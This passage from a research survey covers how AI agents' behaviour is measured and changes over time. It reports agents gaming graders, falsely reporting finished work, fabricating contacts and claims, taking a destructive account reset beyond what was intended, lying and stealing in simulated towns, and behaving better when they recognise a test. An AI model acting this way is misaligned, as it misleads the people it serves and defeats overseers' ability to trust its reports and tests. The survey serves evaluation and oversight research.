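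*Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes research that attributes supposedly emergent abilities to a combination of memory, linguistic knowledge and learning from examples in the prompt. If so, older models might also show some "new" abilities when given better examples.

All of this concerns models that differ in size or training. An agent with fixed weights can't cross that kind of threshold while it works, but one new note or tool may still supply the last missing step.

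### When the agent recognises a test

Evaluation awareness is a system's recognition, right or wrong, that somebody is testing it. It can make an unchanged agent look reformed. Suppose an agent breaks the refund policy in 12% of the cases it takes to be real and in 2% of those it takes to be tests. If it takes a share a of the probes to be tests, the team will observe

a × 2% + (1 − a) × 12%

In week one, the agent recognises 10% of the probes as tests, and the team records a violation rate of 11%. By week twelve, after a model update, it recognises 60%, and the recorded rate is 6%. Violations seem to have almost halved, but the rate with real customers is still 12%. Conversely, if the team makes its probes more realistic halfway through the study, the recorded rate will rise and look like a new propensity.

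In *Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3*, Bharadwaj and Kirk (2026) measured how the rate of evaluation awareness changed in an open model whose developers have published saved versions from every stage of training. They gave each version the same 444 safety prompts, eight times each, and used a judge model to find reasoning that considered whether the prompt was a test. At the end of pre-training, about 1.2% of the reasoning did so. The rate rose when the developers trained the model on example answers, dropped sharply after they trained it on pairs of better and worse answers, and then grew by about half on average during reinforcement learning.

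Part of this may be a habit of speech. Another model wrote the safety-related example answers, and 21% of those sampled mentioned the possibility of a test, so a model trained to imitate them would learn to mention it too. Bharadwaj and Kirk had no access to the answers produced during reinforcement learning and can't explain the later rise. They also doubt whether the results apply to the most advanced models, which companies train differently.

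Commercial models have mostly, but not always, become more likely to mention being tested. According to the forum post *Where we are on evaluation awareness*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 10% to 15% of behavioural audits, compared with 1% to 3% for earlier models. According to *Tim Hua's Shortform*, Anthropic saw the tendency increase during that model's post-training. But AISI found that an early version of Claude Opus 4.5, a later model, mentioned the possibility of being tested less often than Sonnet 4.5 did. Both models could tell tests from real use when AISI asked them to, so Opus 4.5 may have been just as able to recognise a test but less inclined to say so.

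Counting a model's remarks about being tested may miss awareness that it doesn't express. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) examined the internal activity of six open models. It averaged the difference in activity within 16 pairs of prompts that differed only in wording such as "a real user" or "an AI evaluator". The resulting measure separated real chats from benchmark questions in every model, scoring above 0.7 at the best layer (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Yet at least 93.9% of each model's outputs gave no sign of awareness, and the measure hardly predicted which ones would. The separation isn't conclusive evidence of awareness, because chats and benchmark questions also differ in topic, style and length, though the matched pairs reduce this concern.

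Montoya, Haskins and Adams demonstrate this more directly in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*. They trained coding models to add a certain kind of annotation more often in test-like settings than in ordinary ones. After they suppressed every detectable mention of testing in one model's reasoning, a gap of 7.0 percentage points between the two settings remained. In a smaller model, the gap was 65.3 points. Because the researchers deliberately trained the models to behave differently, this shows that awareness of testing can affect behaviour without any detectable mention in the reasoning, but not that it commonly does.

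Researchers disagree about how much a model's awareness of being tested changes its behaviour. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarises two conflicting results. Schoen and colleagues found in 2025 that adding or removing thoughts about testing changed how often models took covert actions, but Knecht and colleagues found in 2026 that doing the same to open models had at most small effects on their answers. Anthropic suppressed the internal signs of awareness in Claude Opus 4.6 and saw modest increases in some kinds of misbehaviour, according to a passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*. For Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic again reported "only modest behavioral effects".

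An earlier study by AISI and the research company Goodfire, which Bharadwaj and Kirk build on, found that 3% to 6% of runs mentioned a test and that those runs refused harmful requests 3 to 18 percentage points more often. Even at the top of both ranges, spoken awareness of a test would inflate the overall refusal rate by only about one percentage point (0.06 × 18). The effect may be smaller, because prompts that look like tests also tend to be ones that models refuse anyway. On these figures, spoken awareness couldn't explain a fall in violations from 11% to 6%, but awareness that models don't mention might, since nobody knows how common it is.

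The shop's team should therefore vary the signs of testing in both its early and late tests. It could give week-one and week-twelve forks the same complaints in two versions, one that resembles the probe battery and one rebuilt from real customers' messages, with realistic order histories and tool responses. If the later forks behave better only in the version that looks like a test, the improvement probably comes from recognising the test. If they improve equally in both, awareness is a less likely explanation, though an agent may notice clues that the team missed. OpenAI warns in a note added to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings, and that readers should consider that absence alongside the findings on evaluation awareness.

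The refunds that agents grant to real customers are the best check, because there is no test for the agents to recognise. If violations fall from 11% to 6% on the probes but stay at 12% in a random sample of real complaints, the team should rely on the 12% figure.

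## What has been learned from agents watched for weeks and months in the real world?

An agent that sells to real customers or writes to real charities meets situations that no test designer would have thought of. Researchers also have much less control than they would in a test, because they can't rerun a month and seldom have more than one copy of the agent. One of the longest public records of such agents comes from the AI Village, an experiment run by AI Digest, a project that tracks what AI systems can do.

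### How the AI Village works

Tekofsky's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* (2026) covers the first nine months, from April to December 2025, when the organisers gave 16 goals to agents built on 19 models. The goals ranged from raising money for charity to playing chess, and each took 20 to 80 hours. Every agent had its own computer, internet access, a Google account and a place in a shared group chat. The Village started with four agents running for two hours each weekday, and by the last quarter of the year it had ten running for four to five hours. Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* (2026), an outside observer's account, reports 27 agents running for eight hours a day.

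Agents in the AI Village keep their memories from one goal to the next. Binksmith (2026) explains in *How the AI Village works* that after every 40 actions, such as clicks and messages, the scaffold prompts an agent to write down whatever it wants to remember, adds this text to the agent's memory and starts a new session. When the memory gets too long, the agent has to shorten it. One agent, built on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, has been active for 2,038 hours and taken 358,414 actions on its computer, according to AI Digest's *Gemini 2.5 Pro*. If the 40-action rule applied throughout, that agent has added to its memory about 9,000 times.

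At first anyone could post in the group chat, and people helped the agents, sent them on errands and sometimes trolled them. The organisers later closed the chat to outsiders, but their accounts differ on when. Tekofsky describes the agents as working without people in the chat from July 2025, while Binksmith says it stayed open until August. Researchers would need the right date to compare the agents' behaviour before and after the closure. The organisers have published their records for such research, and AI Digest's *AI Village dataset* comes with a dated log of changes to prompts, tools, memory and membership. AI Digest warns users to read the log before drawing conclusions about behaviour over time.

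### Lost lists and chess engines

Several agents stopped pursuing their assigned goals. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 would work on spreadsheets instead, sometimes for weeks. While the agents were organising an event, o3 referred to a nonexistent list of 93 contacts. The others believed it, and every agent lost more than eight hours as a result.

Gemini 2.5 Pro spent most of two weeks failing to list a product in its online shop because it kept clicking in the wrong place. It recorded the failures in its memory as faults in the system, concluded that it was trapped, and published "A Desperate Message from a Trapped AI: My Plea for Help". (A "belief" of this kind is something the agent writes and acts on, whatever else may or may not lie behind it.)

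In the chess tournament, the only wins by checkmate came from agents that used Stockfish, a chess program, instead of choosing their own moves. DeepSeek-V3.2 won a tournament this way. Someone who saw only the final standings would have thought that it played good chess.

*What Do We Tell the Humans?* (Tekofsky, 2025) traces through agents' emails how another false claim grew as it passed between them. The agents had built an online tool that checks whether people qualify for benefits and offered it to charities. Only Heifer International replied, with two rejections. Claude Sonnet 4.5 told the other agents that the charity had declined but had also "validated" the tool. Claude Opus 4.1, which had received one of the rejections itself, stored both versions in its memory. Dozens of emails later, it was telling charities that Heifer was deploying the tool around the world. During this goal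 and a later one, the Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails, most of them containing false claims. Only a few dozen reached anyone, because the agents had also invented most of the addresses.

The rejection was still in Opus 4.1's memory, which the scaffold put into every prompt, so in Zhu and colleagues' terms this was an error of use, and a better search tool wouldn't have prevented it. Tekofsky suspects a different cause for some of o3's errors. When o3 lacked a name or password, it would make up a plausible placeholder, and the warning that it was made up could then be lost when o3 shortened its memory. Kozobarich describes a more general form of this loss, in which an agent's memory, after enough summaries, keeps a conclusion but not the doubts that came with it.

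### Sixty-four stated intentions

None of these examples establishes that an agent meant to deceive anyone. In November 2025, Tekofsky wrote that the organisers hadn't noticed any case in which an agent said in its chain of thought that it intended to lie and then lied. They then reviewed 109,000 summaries of agents' reasoning and found 64 cases in which an agent said it would make something up and then did so, for instance by reporting a fake web address or an action it never took.

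That is about one summary in 1,700, but this isn't a reliable estimate of how often agents deceive. Tekofsky doesn't describe the search method or estimate how many cases it missed. A summary may also omit the relevant part of the reasoning, and agents can fabricate things without saying so in their reasoning. For example, the reasoning behind the Heifer emails contained no stated intention to mislead.

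The rise from no known cases to 64 is stronger evidence about the observers than about the agents. Some of the cases may have happened after November, but unless nearly all of them did, people who had followed the agents for months missed cases that a systematic search could find.

### New models and old memories

Tekofsky reports large improvements during 2025, and most of the evidence for them compares different models. GPT-5.2 hasn't abandoned goals the way o3 did, and Gemini 3 Pro persists where Gemini 2.5 Pro gave up. Claude Opus 4.5 played 15 chess matches and made 18 exhibits for an online museum, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet played 8 matches and made 8 exhibits.

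The chess and museum figures are the most useful because both agents were pursuing the same goal in the same Village. However, Sonnet had months of memories, while Opus 4.5 was a newcomer. Some of the gap could come from those memories, and running a second copy of Sonnet with an empty memory would have shown how much. The figures don't show that any agent got better with experience.

Gemini 2.5 Pro provides better evidence of change within one instance. By 2026, its complaints about the system had grown into a "Hostile Environment Manifesto" with supposed proof of an intelligent adversary. *Saving Gemini* (Tekofsky, 2026) describes how the organisers asked the other agents to help. Some told Gemini that it was mistaken, one suggested playing a game instead, and several urged it not to dismantle its firewall. Within nine minutes it had followed their advice and found that everything worked.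 The correction was in its memory at the end of the day and was still there a week later. Gemini also began to accept the Village's goals again, but it was no better at achieving them and now blamed bugs for its misclicks.

The records date this change to within minutes, which is rare for a deployed agent. They don't show how much of the original problem lay in the instance's memory and how much in the model. Tekofsky raises the same question about the online shop, where the agent's notes about faulty buttons led it to expect more faults, and where a fresh instance might or might not have developed the same pattern. Copying the old notes into a fresh instance would help to separate the effects of memory and model. The organisers should also follow the recovered agent for longer than a week, because in 2025 they fixed Gemini's computer and talked to Gemini until it seemed better, yet a similar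 belief returned the next year.

There is also a little evidence of learning. In one game, the agents built a video game together while secret saboteurs among them tried to slip in references to eggs. Tekofsky (2026), in *Can Agents Fool Each Other?*, reports that only Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 did this undetected, both on their second attempt, after learning from earlier failures. But agents became saboteurs by rolling a virtual die each day, so luck decided how many attempts each one got. Two successes are also too few to rule out chance.

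### The same fundraiser a year later

In 2025 the agents raised about $2,000 for charity. The organisers held another fundraiser in 2026 with the latest models, which ran for a similar number of hours and raised $510. In *More capable AI, less money raised*, Tekofsky (2026) nevertheless considers the newer agents more impressive. They produced several websites, a promotional video and a quiz.

The main difference was the audience. Most of the 2025 donations came from people who were watching the agents and could advise them in the chat. In 2026 the chat was closed to people, fewer people were watching, and an AI-run fundraiser was no longer much of a novelty. The agents had also just spent a week on social media built for AI agents, and they addressed most of their appeals to other AIs.

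Kozobarich notes that the rules had changed too, and the agents were no longer allowed to contact strangers unprompted. The organisers had introduced restrictions of this kind after the false emails of 2025, so the earlier agents' behaviour had changed the conditions for later ones. Under these rules, the 2026 agents put more work into proving that donations were safe than into finding donors.

The models, the rules and the audience all changed between the two fundraisers, so we can't tell from the two totals how much each change contributed to the difference. Running the 2025 models again alongside the new ones wouldn't fully solve the problem, because the two teams would compete for the same donors. If they took turns instead, the second team would face people who had already given. The organisers could get a better measure of the agents' abilities by asking people to judge the websites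 and videos from both years without knowing which year each came from.

### What one village can establish

Tekofsky calls the Village's events existence proofs, meaning they show what agents can do but not how often they do it. With only one instance of each model, she can't tell a model's general tendencies from the effects of one instance's memories. The organisers did run a second instance of Claude Opus 4.5 in a different scaffold for four months, and noticed no major difference in competence. This is mildly reassuring about the Village's scaffold, but the comparison was informal and involved only one pair.

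The agents also affect one another's results. In a contest to play the most games in a week, agents announced which games they were doing well at, and others copied them and scored higher. When the organisers repeated the contest without shared information, agents stuck with the first game they found. An agent's score in the original contest therefore depended partly on the other agents. In other cases the group hindered its members, as with o3's list, and in a few experiments a single agent was usually about as effective as the whole Village.

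Agents can show evaluation awareness even when they are doing real work. By late 2025, they more often assumed that they were in training or a test, and Gemini 3 Pro gave the date as a day "in this simulation".

### Could the Village have predicted the attack on Hugging Face?

After OpenAI published its report on the Hugging Face attack in August 2026, the Village's organisers argued that many of the attack's dynamics could have been predicted from what they had observed. Agents in the Village had also made themselves leaders, formed teams with their own goals, left notes for one another and accepted questionable instructions from other agents. Some agents in both places had refused to go along.

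Despite these similarities, the two settings were very different. The Village had 27 instances, each of a different model, with internet access, a chat and an address to write to for help. OpenAI's agents ran on only two models and weren't supposed to communicate. Cooperation in a chat provided for agents is weak evidence of whether isolated agents would build a secret one.

The organisers also list differences. They hadn't seen agents abandon their goals for the good of the group, and they hadn't specifically studied time pressure. They also hadn't seen agents resort to desperate strategies when a task was impossible. One of their examples is the goal of reducing global poverty, where they say no agent overstepped the bounds. That is generous, given that the Heifer emails were sent in pursuit of this goal. They suggest that Village agents avoid despair, and the misbehaviour it can cause,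 because nobody rewards or selects them for success. As evidence, they cite Gemini 2.5 Pro, which struggled with easy and hard tasks alike, fell into despair and then misbehaved. This case may link despair to misbehaviour, but it doesn't support the explanation about rewards, because nobody rewarded Gemini for success either.

Hindsight is a bigger problem. The organisers admit they chose observations to fit the events at OpenAI, and in a dataset of about 1.14 million computer actions, someone searching afterwards will find an example of almost anything. Suppose the records contain examples of 90% of the dynamics that occurred at OpenAI and 85% of equally plausible dynamics that didn't. Finding a particular dynamic in the Village would then multiply the odds that it occurred at OpenAI by only 0.90/0.85, or about 1.06.

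The organisers also claim, more modestly, that the incident surprised them less than it did most people. This is plausible, because anyone who has watched agents organise themselves for a year should expect them to do it elsewhere. To show that the Village can be used to predict such incidents, the organisers would have to record forecasts about another group of agents in advance, including what they expect not to happen, and count the wrong forecasts as well as the right ones.

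### A shop run by Claude

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) more closely resembles the invented shop in earlier sections. Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI systems, had a Claude agent called Claudius run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Claudius found products, set prices and dealt with customers, who were mostly Anthropic employees, while people stocked the shelves.

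The first phase lasted a month in early 2025, according to Particle.news' *Anthropic Concludes Project Vend After Shopkeeping AI's Operational Failures*, and used Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic reports that the shop lost money. Customers talked Claudius into discounts and free items, and it sold metal cubes for less than it had paid. When an employee pointed out that nearly all the customers were receiving the staff discount, Claudius announced a plan to end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. Someone who read only the announcement would have recorded a change of strategy and missed the reversal.

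A stranger change began on 31 March, when Claudius described a conversation with an employee who didn't exist, then claimed to have signed a contract in person at the home address of the Simpsons, the cartoon family. The next morning it promised to deliver products while wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When employees objected, it tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security staff. It then recorded a meeting that never took place, in which it had supposedly learned that the episode was an April Fool's joke, and went back to normal. Anthropic doesn't know what caused the episode or how the agent recovered. Because the episode fell between two ordinary days, a weekly probe battery could easily have missed it.

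In the second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, Claudius ran first on Claude Sonnet 4 and later on Sonnet 4.5. It could now see what it had paid for each item, keep customer records and collect payment before it ordered. New instructions made it research prices and delivery times before quoting them. A second agent made custom merchandise, and a third, Seymour Cash, acted as chief executive. The business expanded to New York and London, and weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared.

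Judging the chief executive's record by one measure can be misleading. After its arrival, discounts fell by about 80% and free items by half. But refunds tripled, store credits doubled, and Seymour Cash approved requests for leniency about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic doesn't give the total value of these concessions. If the shop had originally given 100 discounts of $2 and 10 refunds of $20, for example, they would have cost $400. With 80% fewer discounts and three times as many refunds, the total would have been $640. The shop could therefore have become more generous even as discounts fell. Comparing the whole mix of concessions, as the distance measures do for an agent's actions, would reveal the shift from discounts to refunds and credits.

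Anthropic thinks the business may have become profitable in spite of its chief executive, and gives more credit to the new procedures and tools. But it can't separate the effects of these changes, because the new model, instructions, tools and roles arrived together, as IntuitionLabs' *Andon Labs' Project Vend* (2026) points out. Employees had also begun to tire of asking for discounts, so some of Claudius's new firmness may just reflect less pressure from customers.

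The testing exposed other weaknesses. Claudius and Seymour Cash were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions months ahead, until an employee told them that US law forbids it. In a vote on the chief executive's name, Claudius accepted an employee's unsupported claim to speak for many colleagues, and eventually announced that a member of staff had been elected chief executive. When the testing slowed down, Anthropic let Wall Street Journal reporters try to exploit the agent, and they also found ways to get things free.

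### Simulated and real shops

Before the real shop, Andon Labs built Vending-Bench, a test in which a model runs a simulated vending machine business. IntuitionLabs, a consultancy, reports that some models can build substantial net worth over a simulated year. That result agrees with the second phase of Project Vend insofar as agents in both settings can handle the routine parts of the business.

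Showing that the simulation predicts real results would require a stricter comparison, in which several models run both businesses with the same tools and researchers check whether the models rank in the same order in each. Anthropic's two reports don't include such a comparison, and the real shop's models and tools changed along the way.

Anthropic says simulations "only get you so far", and the onion contract and the disputed vote show why. A simulation can include customers who haggle, but its designers first have to imagine each kind of trick. The real shop wasn't typical, though, because its customers knew how language models work and enjoyed fooling this one. A simulation might predict an ordinary shop better than it predicts Anthropic's lunchroom. Researchers can also add tricks from the real shop to a simulation and repeat them with many copies of the agent.

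### Two weeks of deliberate provocation

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) invited people to try to break their agents. Over two weeks in February 2026, twenty AI researchers interacted with six agents that had email accounts, persistent memory and almost unrestricted control of their own virtual machines, and could rewrite their own operating instructions. Four agents ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6, all in the OpenClaw scaffold. Each agent had an owner, but other people could also talk to it, contrary to OpenClaw's security advice.

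In the first case, a researcher who wasn't the agent's owner asked it to keep a fictional password secret, then to delete the email that contained it. The agent had no tool for deleting emails. Under repeated pressure, it proposed resetting the whole email account, asked for confirmation, and went ahead. It reported that the reset was complete, but it had disabled its own email client, losing access to its mail, and had not reliably checked that the secret was gone.

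In other cases, agents disclosed sensitive information, wasted computing resources or passed unsafe practices to one another. The team identified ten vulnerabilities and recorded six instances of safe behaviour. It didn't try to estimate failure rates, reasoning that one counterexample is enough to prove a system is vulnerable. The number of cases can't be compared with the Village's, because twenty people looking for weaknesses will find more of them than ordinary users would in the same two weeks.

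The study shows more about the agents' weaknesses than about how their behaviour develops over time. People initiated most of the agents' actions, and the agents rarely used the scheduling tools that would have let them work alone. Their behaviour changed over the two weeks, but often because somebody changed the set-up. One agent kept answering the same emails until its owner, after several days of revising its instructions, limited it to unread ones. Scheduled tasks often failed until an OpenClaw upgrade on 10 February fixed them. Without a record of that upgrade, the agents might have seemed to become more reliable with practice.

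### Findings that recur

Agents made false statements about their work in all three projects. In the Village, Claude Opus 4 claimed to have completed more than 50 benchmark tests when it had done only a fraction of them. Claudius told customers to pay into an account that it had made up. Several of the agents in *Agents of Chaos* said they had finished tasks when the state of the system showed they had not. Researchers using the AI Village dataset are therefore told to treat an agent's report as a claim to be checked against the screenshots.

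Agents in all three also gave in too easily. Claudius gave way to customers, the agents that Shapira and colleagues studied obeyed people who weren't their owners, and Village agents adopted o3's list. Anthropic suspects that training models to be helpful is partly responsible. Adding another agent as a check doesn't necessarily help. Seymour Cash, for example, ran on the same model as Claudius and shared many of its blind spots. Kozobarich describes a case from *Agents of Chaos* in which two agents rightly rejected a suspicious request, but both relied on the same possibly compromised sign of identity and counted their agreement as a second check.

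The effects of corrections are less predictable. Claudius dropped its plan to end discounts within days, while Gemini 2.5 Pro kept its correction for at least a week. In another Village incident that Kozobarich reports, agents spent a day searching for a document that had never existed. When people told them so, the agents treated the correction as an attempt to deny their experience, and one of them later included the episode in a history of the Village as a formative moment. After correcting an agent, an operator should therefore check its memory and those of the agents it works with.

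Claude models took part in all three projects, so some of these similarities could come from one developer's training. But other developers' models also made false statements, as when o3 invented the contact list and when the agent running on Kimi K2.5 announced the email reset.

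## What do simulated societies show, and can their course be predicted early?

In a simulation, researchers can give several groups of agents the same town, rules and jobs, change only the model behind them, and compare the results. They cannot restart the AI Village from its first day to see whether the same things would happen again.

The best-known early example is Smallville, a town inspired by the video game The Sims. For *Generative Agents* (2023), Stanford researchers filled it with twenty-five agents that recorded their experiences, condensed them into more general reflections, and used both to plan their days. The researchers aimed for believable behaviour, and their runs covered only one to seven simulated days. In 2024, Project Sid ran much larger groups of agents in Minecraft for four hours, or twelve days of game time. These agents took on specialised jobs and passed on customs,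 including a religion. Each project used models from a single developer.

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) compares models from four developers in a simulation that ran for about two weeks. The researchers work for Emergence AI, a company that builds AI agents for businesses.

### Five worlds of ten agents

The team ran five worlds, each a copy of the same town with more than 40 locations and ten agents. In four worlds, all ten agents used the same model: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast or GPT-5-mini. The fifth had three agents each on Gemini and Grok and two each on Claude and GPT-5-mini. Every world had the same ten roles, such as risk researcher and conflict mediator, and the same set of about 120 tools.

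Agents constantly lose energy and die if they run out. Recharging costs credits, and each agent starts with three. Agents can earn more by presenting their achievements to the others, who vote on who deserves a grant. They can also ask for gifts or steal. The rules forbid violence, theft and arson, but the team gave the agents tools for all three to see which ones would use them. Agents can propose laws at the town hall, and a proposal that wins 70% support can change the constitution or remove an agent.

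### Three of the eleven indicators

Akkil and colleagues describe each world with eleven indicators, including the number of survivors, the share of buildings that agents visit, and how unequally agents hold credits.

One counts crimes, meaning successful punches, thefts and arson attacks. A program can do this reliably because each crime has its own tool.

Another measure is the share of votes cast in favour of proposals. The team treats 55% to 85% as healthy and anything higher as rubber-stamping. The Claude world scored 98%, but calling that rubber-stamping may be unfair. A proposal passed automatically once six other agents had backed its proposer, and the 58 proposals drew 332 votes, an average of 5.7 each. If voting closed once a proposal passed, up to three agents per proposal never had the chance to object.

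The indicator for soft violations covers lies, bribes and vote-buying. These happen in ordinary speech, so no tool call reveals them. A judge model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read all 70,489 logged actions, and the team checked its flags against the database. In the typical confirmed case, an agent told several others that it had no credits and would shut down, but the credit ledger showed that it still had some. Each agent's prompt states its current balance, so an honest mistake is unlikely.

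When the team checked the 28 flags for deception in the mixed world, it confirmed 12, rejected 7 and couldn't verify 9. The judge had flagged some truthful complaints about theft and arson as lies. The team also found about 25 offers to buy votes in the Grok world, but could confirm only two completed deals across all five worlds.

The database can show that a claim was false, but not that the speaker knew it was false. One confirmed case of misinformation concerns Lux, a new agent that someone in the mixed world had proposed creating. The town hall marked the proposal as implemented, and the survivors published a welcome letter, but Lux never appeared. An agent that spoke of Lux as real may have believed the town hall's record.

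It's also unclear whether anyone had told the agents not to lie. Akkil and colleagues list deception among the forbidden acts, but the prompts and constitution they reprint explicitly forbid only violence, theft and arson.

### What happened in each world

The crime figures below come from Emergence AI's *Emergence World*, the company's own web page about the study, and the rest from the paper:

| World | Survivors out of ten | Crimes | Articles added to the constitution | Confirmed deceptions |
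|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 10 | 0 | 32 | 18 |
| Gemini | 10 | 683 | 12 | 5 |
| Mixed | 3 | 352 | 15 | 12 |
| Grok | 0 | 183 | 0 | 4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The Claude agents passed twelve measures on the first day, including a tax on inaction. In the Grok world, one agent punched another within hours, the victim hit back, and all the agents were dead after about four days. The Gemini agents all survived while crimes rose steadily, and they built elaborate shared stories with no basis in the state of their world. The GPT-5-mini agents broke almost no rules, but they cast no votes, neglected their own survival and died within a week.

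The Claude world had 18 confirmed deceptions, the most of any world, but it ran about four times as long as the Grok world, and both averaged roughly one deception a day. The count also depends on how many agents hear a lie, because the same lie told to five agents produces five flags. The judge's 29 flags in the Claude world came from about six episodes. The team set aside 11 of those flags because the agents had declared that they were spreading false claims as an experiment.

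Angelo (2026) reported the results in the Fortune magazine article *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society. Claude was the safest*. Neither the article nor the company's web page mentions the confirmed lies. Akkil and colleagues say the study shouldn't be used to rank models.

### The same models in mixed company

The mixed world lets the team compare agents on the same model in different company. The figures are violations as a share of all actions:

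| Model | Own world | Mixed world |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 5.3% | 4.2% |
| Grok | 4.6% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Claude | 0% | 0.04% |

Akkil and colleagues call this normative drift, meaning that an agent partly adopts the norms of those around it. They suggest that a mostly law-abiding population restrained the Grok agents. But they also describe the Claude agents in the same world as surrounded by a "high-violation majority". The first description fits better, since two Gemini agents committed 216 of the 237 violations the paper counts in that world.

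The fall in Grok's rate is large, but Grok played all ten roles in its own world and only three in the mixed one, so the two rates cover different sets of roles. For instance, the conflict mediator, whose instructions recommend physical confrontations, ran on Gemini in the mixed world. The team argues that the model matters more than the role, because the risk researcher broke rules in 0.07% of its actions on Claude and 3.6% on Grok. This shows that the model matters, but the three Gemini agents in the mixed world ranged from 0.6% to 7.8%, so something else matters too. A fairer comparison would use only the three roles that Grok played in both worlds.

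The evidence for Claude depends on one agent. Kade, the risk researcher, committed no violations in 1,826 actions in the Claude world and three in 4,122 in the mixed world. If Kade's true rate in the Claude world had matched its mixed-world rate, there would still be a 26% chance of seeing no violations there, assuming independent actions. The log is more informative than the rates because it shows that Flora, a Gemini agent, had burned down Kade's home, and the shared library twice, before Kade threatened Flora once and stole from it twice.

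The company concludes that a safe agent can "learn" unsafe norms from its peers. Retaliation is a simpler explanation, because nobody in the Claude world had burned Kade's home. To test this, the team could put a fresh copy of Kade through the same arson attacks. If the copy also stole from Flora, the ten days with badly behaved peers would not be needed to explain the thefts.

Akkil and colleagues also base their claim of normative drift on the mixed world's crime curve, which rose quickly and then levelled off. They suggest that the agents may have developed some restraint. But Emergence AI reports that the curve levelled off when seven of the ten agents died, which left fewer agents to commit crimes.

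### One published run per world

The team ran each world several times but published figures from only one run of each. It says the numbers varied while the overall outcome stayed the same, but doesn't give the number of runs or their results. If the team ran the Grok world three times and it collapsed every time, the true chance of another outcome could still be as high as 63%.

Some published details don't match. The web page gives 352 crimes for the mixed world, while the paper's breakdown by agent adds up to 237. Flora commits 28 arson attacks in that breakdown and 56 in a description of the same run. The paper describes the 15 days once as real time and once as simulated time. These may be the same, since the towns follow New York's clock, but the daily counts cover 17 dates. These discrepancies don't change the broad contrast between the worlds, but they make small differences in rates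 hard to trust.

The prompts may have contributed to that contrast. Each agent's prompt names the model it runs on, so an agent told that it is Grok might act out what it has read about Grok. Swapping the names would test this. The prompt also lists punching among the ways to gain influence, though it adds that violence is criminal. The arson tool's description says to "use it only if your character is driven to destruction, revenge, or chaos". Models could easily take that as an invitation to play a part, which agents that handle real complaints don't receive.

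Emergence AI draws two broad conclusions, one of which is that agent societies reach "tipping points" and then collapse too fast to intervene. The Gemini world doesn't fit this pattern, since its crimes rose almost in a straight line. The GPT-5-mini world may have declined steadily too. If ten agents start with similar energy and lose it at similar rates, they will die at about the same time, so the number of survivors will drop suddenly even though their decline was steady. Tracking the agents' energy could have given several days' warning.

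The other conclusion is that future AI systems need "formally verified safety architectures", meaning software limits with mathematical proofs that they hold. The experiment didn't compare worlds with and without these limits, so it doesn't show that they are needed, though they may be a good idea. A company that builds agents also has a commercial interest in how people think agents should be controlled. The team has released its prompts and logs, so outsiders can check much of its work.

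### One hundred mathematics agents

Google DeepMind ran a different kind of society, in which all the agents used the same model. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the rival company Anthropic, summarises the study in issue 472 of his newsletter, *Import AI*. He reports that 100 agents running on Gemini 3.1 Pro worked on 71 mathematics problems, some of which no one has solved. The agents had a message board, private messages and a shared library that displayed every accepted solution. Their prompt forbade cheating and warned that the organisers would detect it.

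After 57 minutes, the agents had correctly solved 37 problems. Then one agent found a flaw in the automatic grader. Others copied its method from the library and later from messages, and within 27 minutes the group had "solved" the other 34. The apparent solving rate roughly doubled, from 0.65 to 1.26 problems a minute, when the remaining problems should have been the hardest. A monitor that adjusted for difficulty could have detected this, but checking the results every two hours would have shown only a perfect score.

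The researchers sorted the agents into four groups. Sixty-two agents never noticed the flaw. Of the 38 that knew about it, 14 cheated by using it, nine readily and five after hesitating. The other 24 refused and objected, for instance by reporting the flaw or announcing a boycott.

The order of events helps to explain why the five agents changed their minds. They had seen the grader accept false solutions, which made the warning look like a bluff. Each problem also left the pool once somebody had "solved" it, so honest work on it was wasted. Their behaviour changed within minutes, with no change to the model or the prompt. The objectors couldn't stop the cheating because nobody was monitoring the complaints channel and agents couldn't remove false solutions.

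This is better evidence of peer influence than the mixed world provides, because differences between these agents can't come from different models. It still doesn't isolate the cause, because Clark describes a single run. A second group without the shared library would have shown how much the library contributed. We also don't know how most of the group would have responded, because 62 agents noticed nothing.

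### Forecasting from the present state

To help operators predict where a group of agents is heading, Pacchiardi and colleagues propose predictive monitors. A monitor uses a system's present state and upcoming inputs to forecast the system's later behavioural profile. For the shop, a monitor might use the agent's memory and next week's likely complaints to estimate a 30% chance that the agent will break the refund policy on more than a tenth of probes.

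Researchers could train a monitor on sandbox runs by pairing each recorded state and the inputs that followed with the behaviour they later measured. The monitor has to be calibrated, so that events forecast at 30% happen about 30% of the time. Forecasting further ahead is harder because the agent's refunds can change which complaints it receives.

In one early example, cited by Pacchiardi and colleagues, Bigelow and colleagues used a Bayesian model to predict how a language model's behaviour changes as evidence accumulates in its context. Their model covers a single session. For an agent that works for months, a monitor would also have to predict what the agent will write to memory and what it will later retrieve.

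### Small differences that grow

Forecasting works best when similar starting points lead to similar results. In some systems they don't. Suppose two copies of the shop's agent differ by 0.001 on a scale where a difference of 1 means that they handle complaints in plainly different ways. If the difference doubles every day, then after n days it is

0.001 × 2ⁿ

On day five the difference is 0.032, which a probe battery would probably miss. It reaches 0.512 on day nine and passes 1 on day ten. Measuring the starting state a thousand times more precisely would extend the forecast by only ten days, because a difference of 0.000001 would take 20 days to pass 1.

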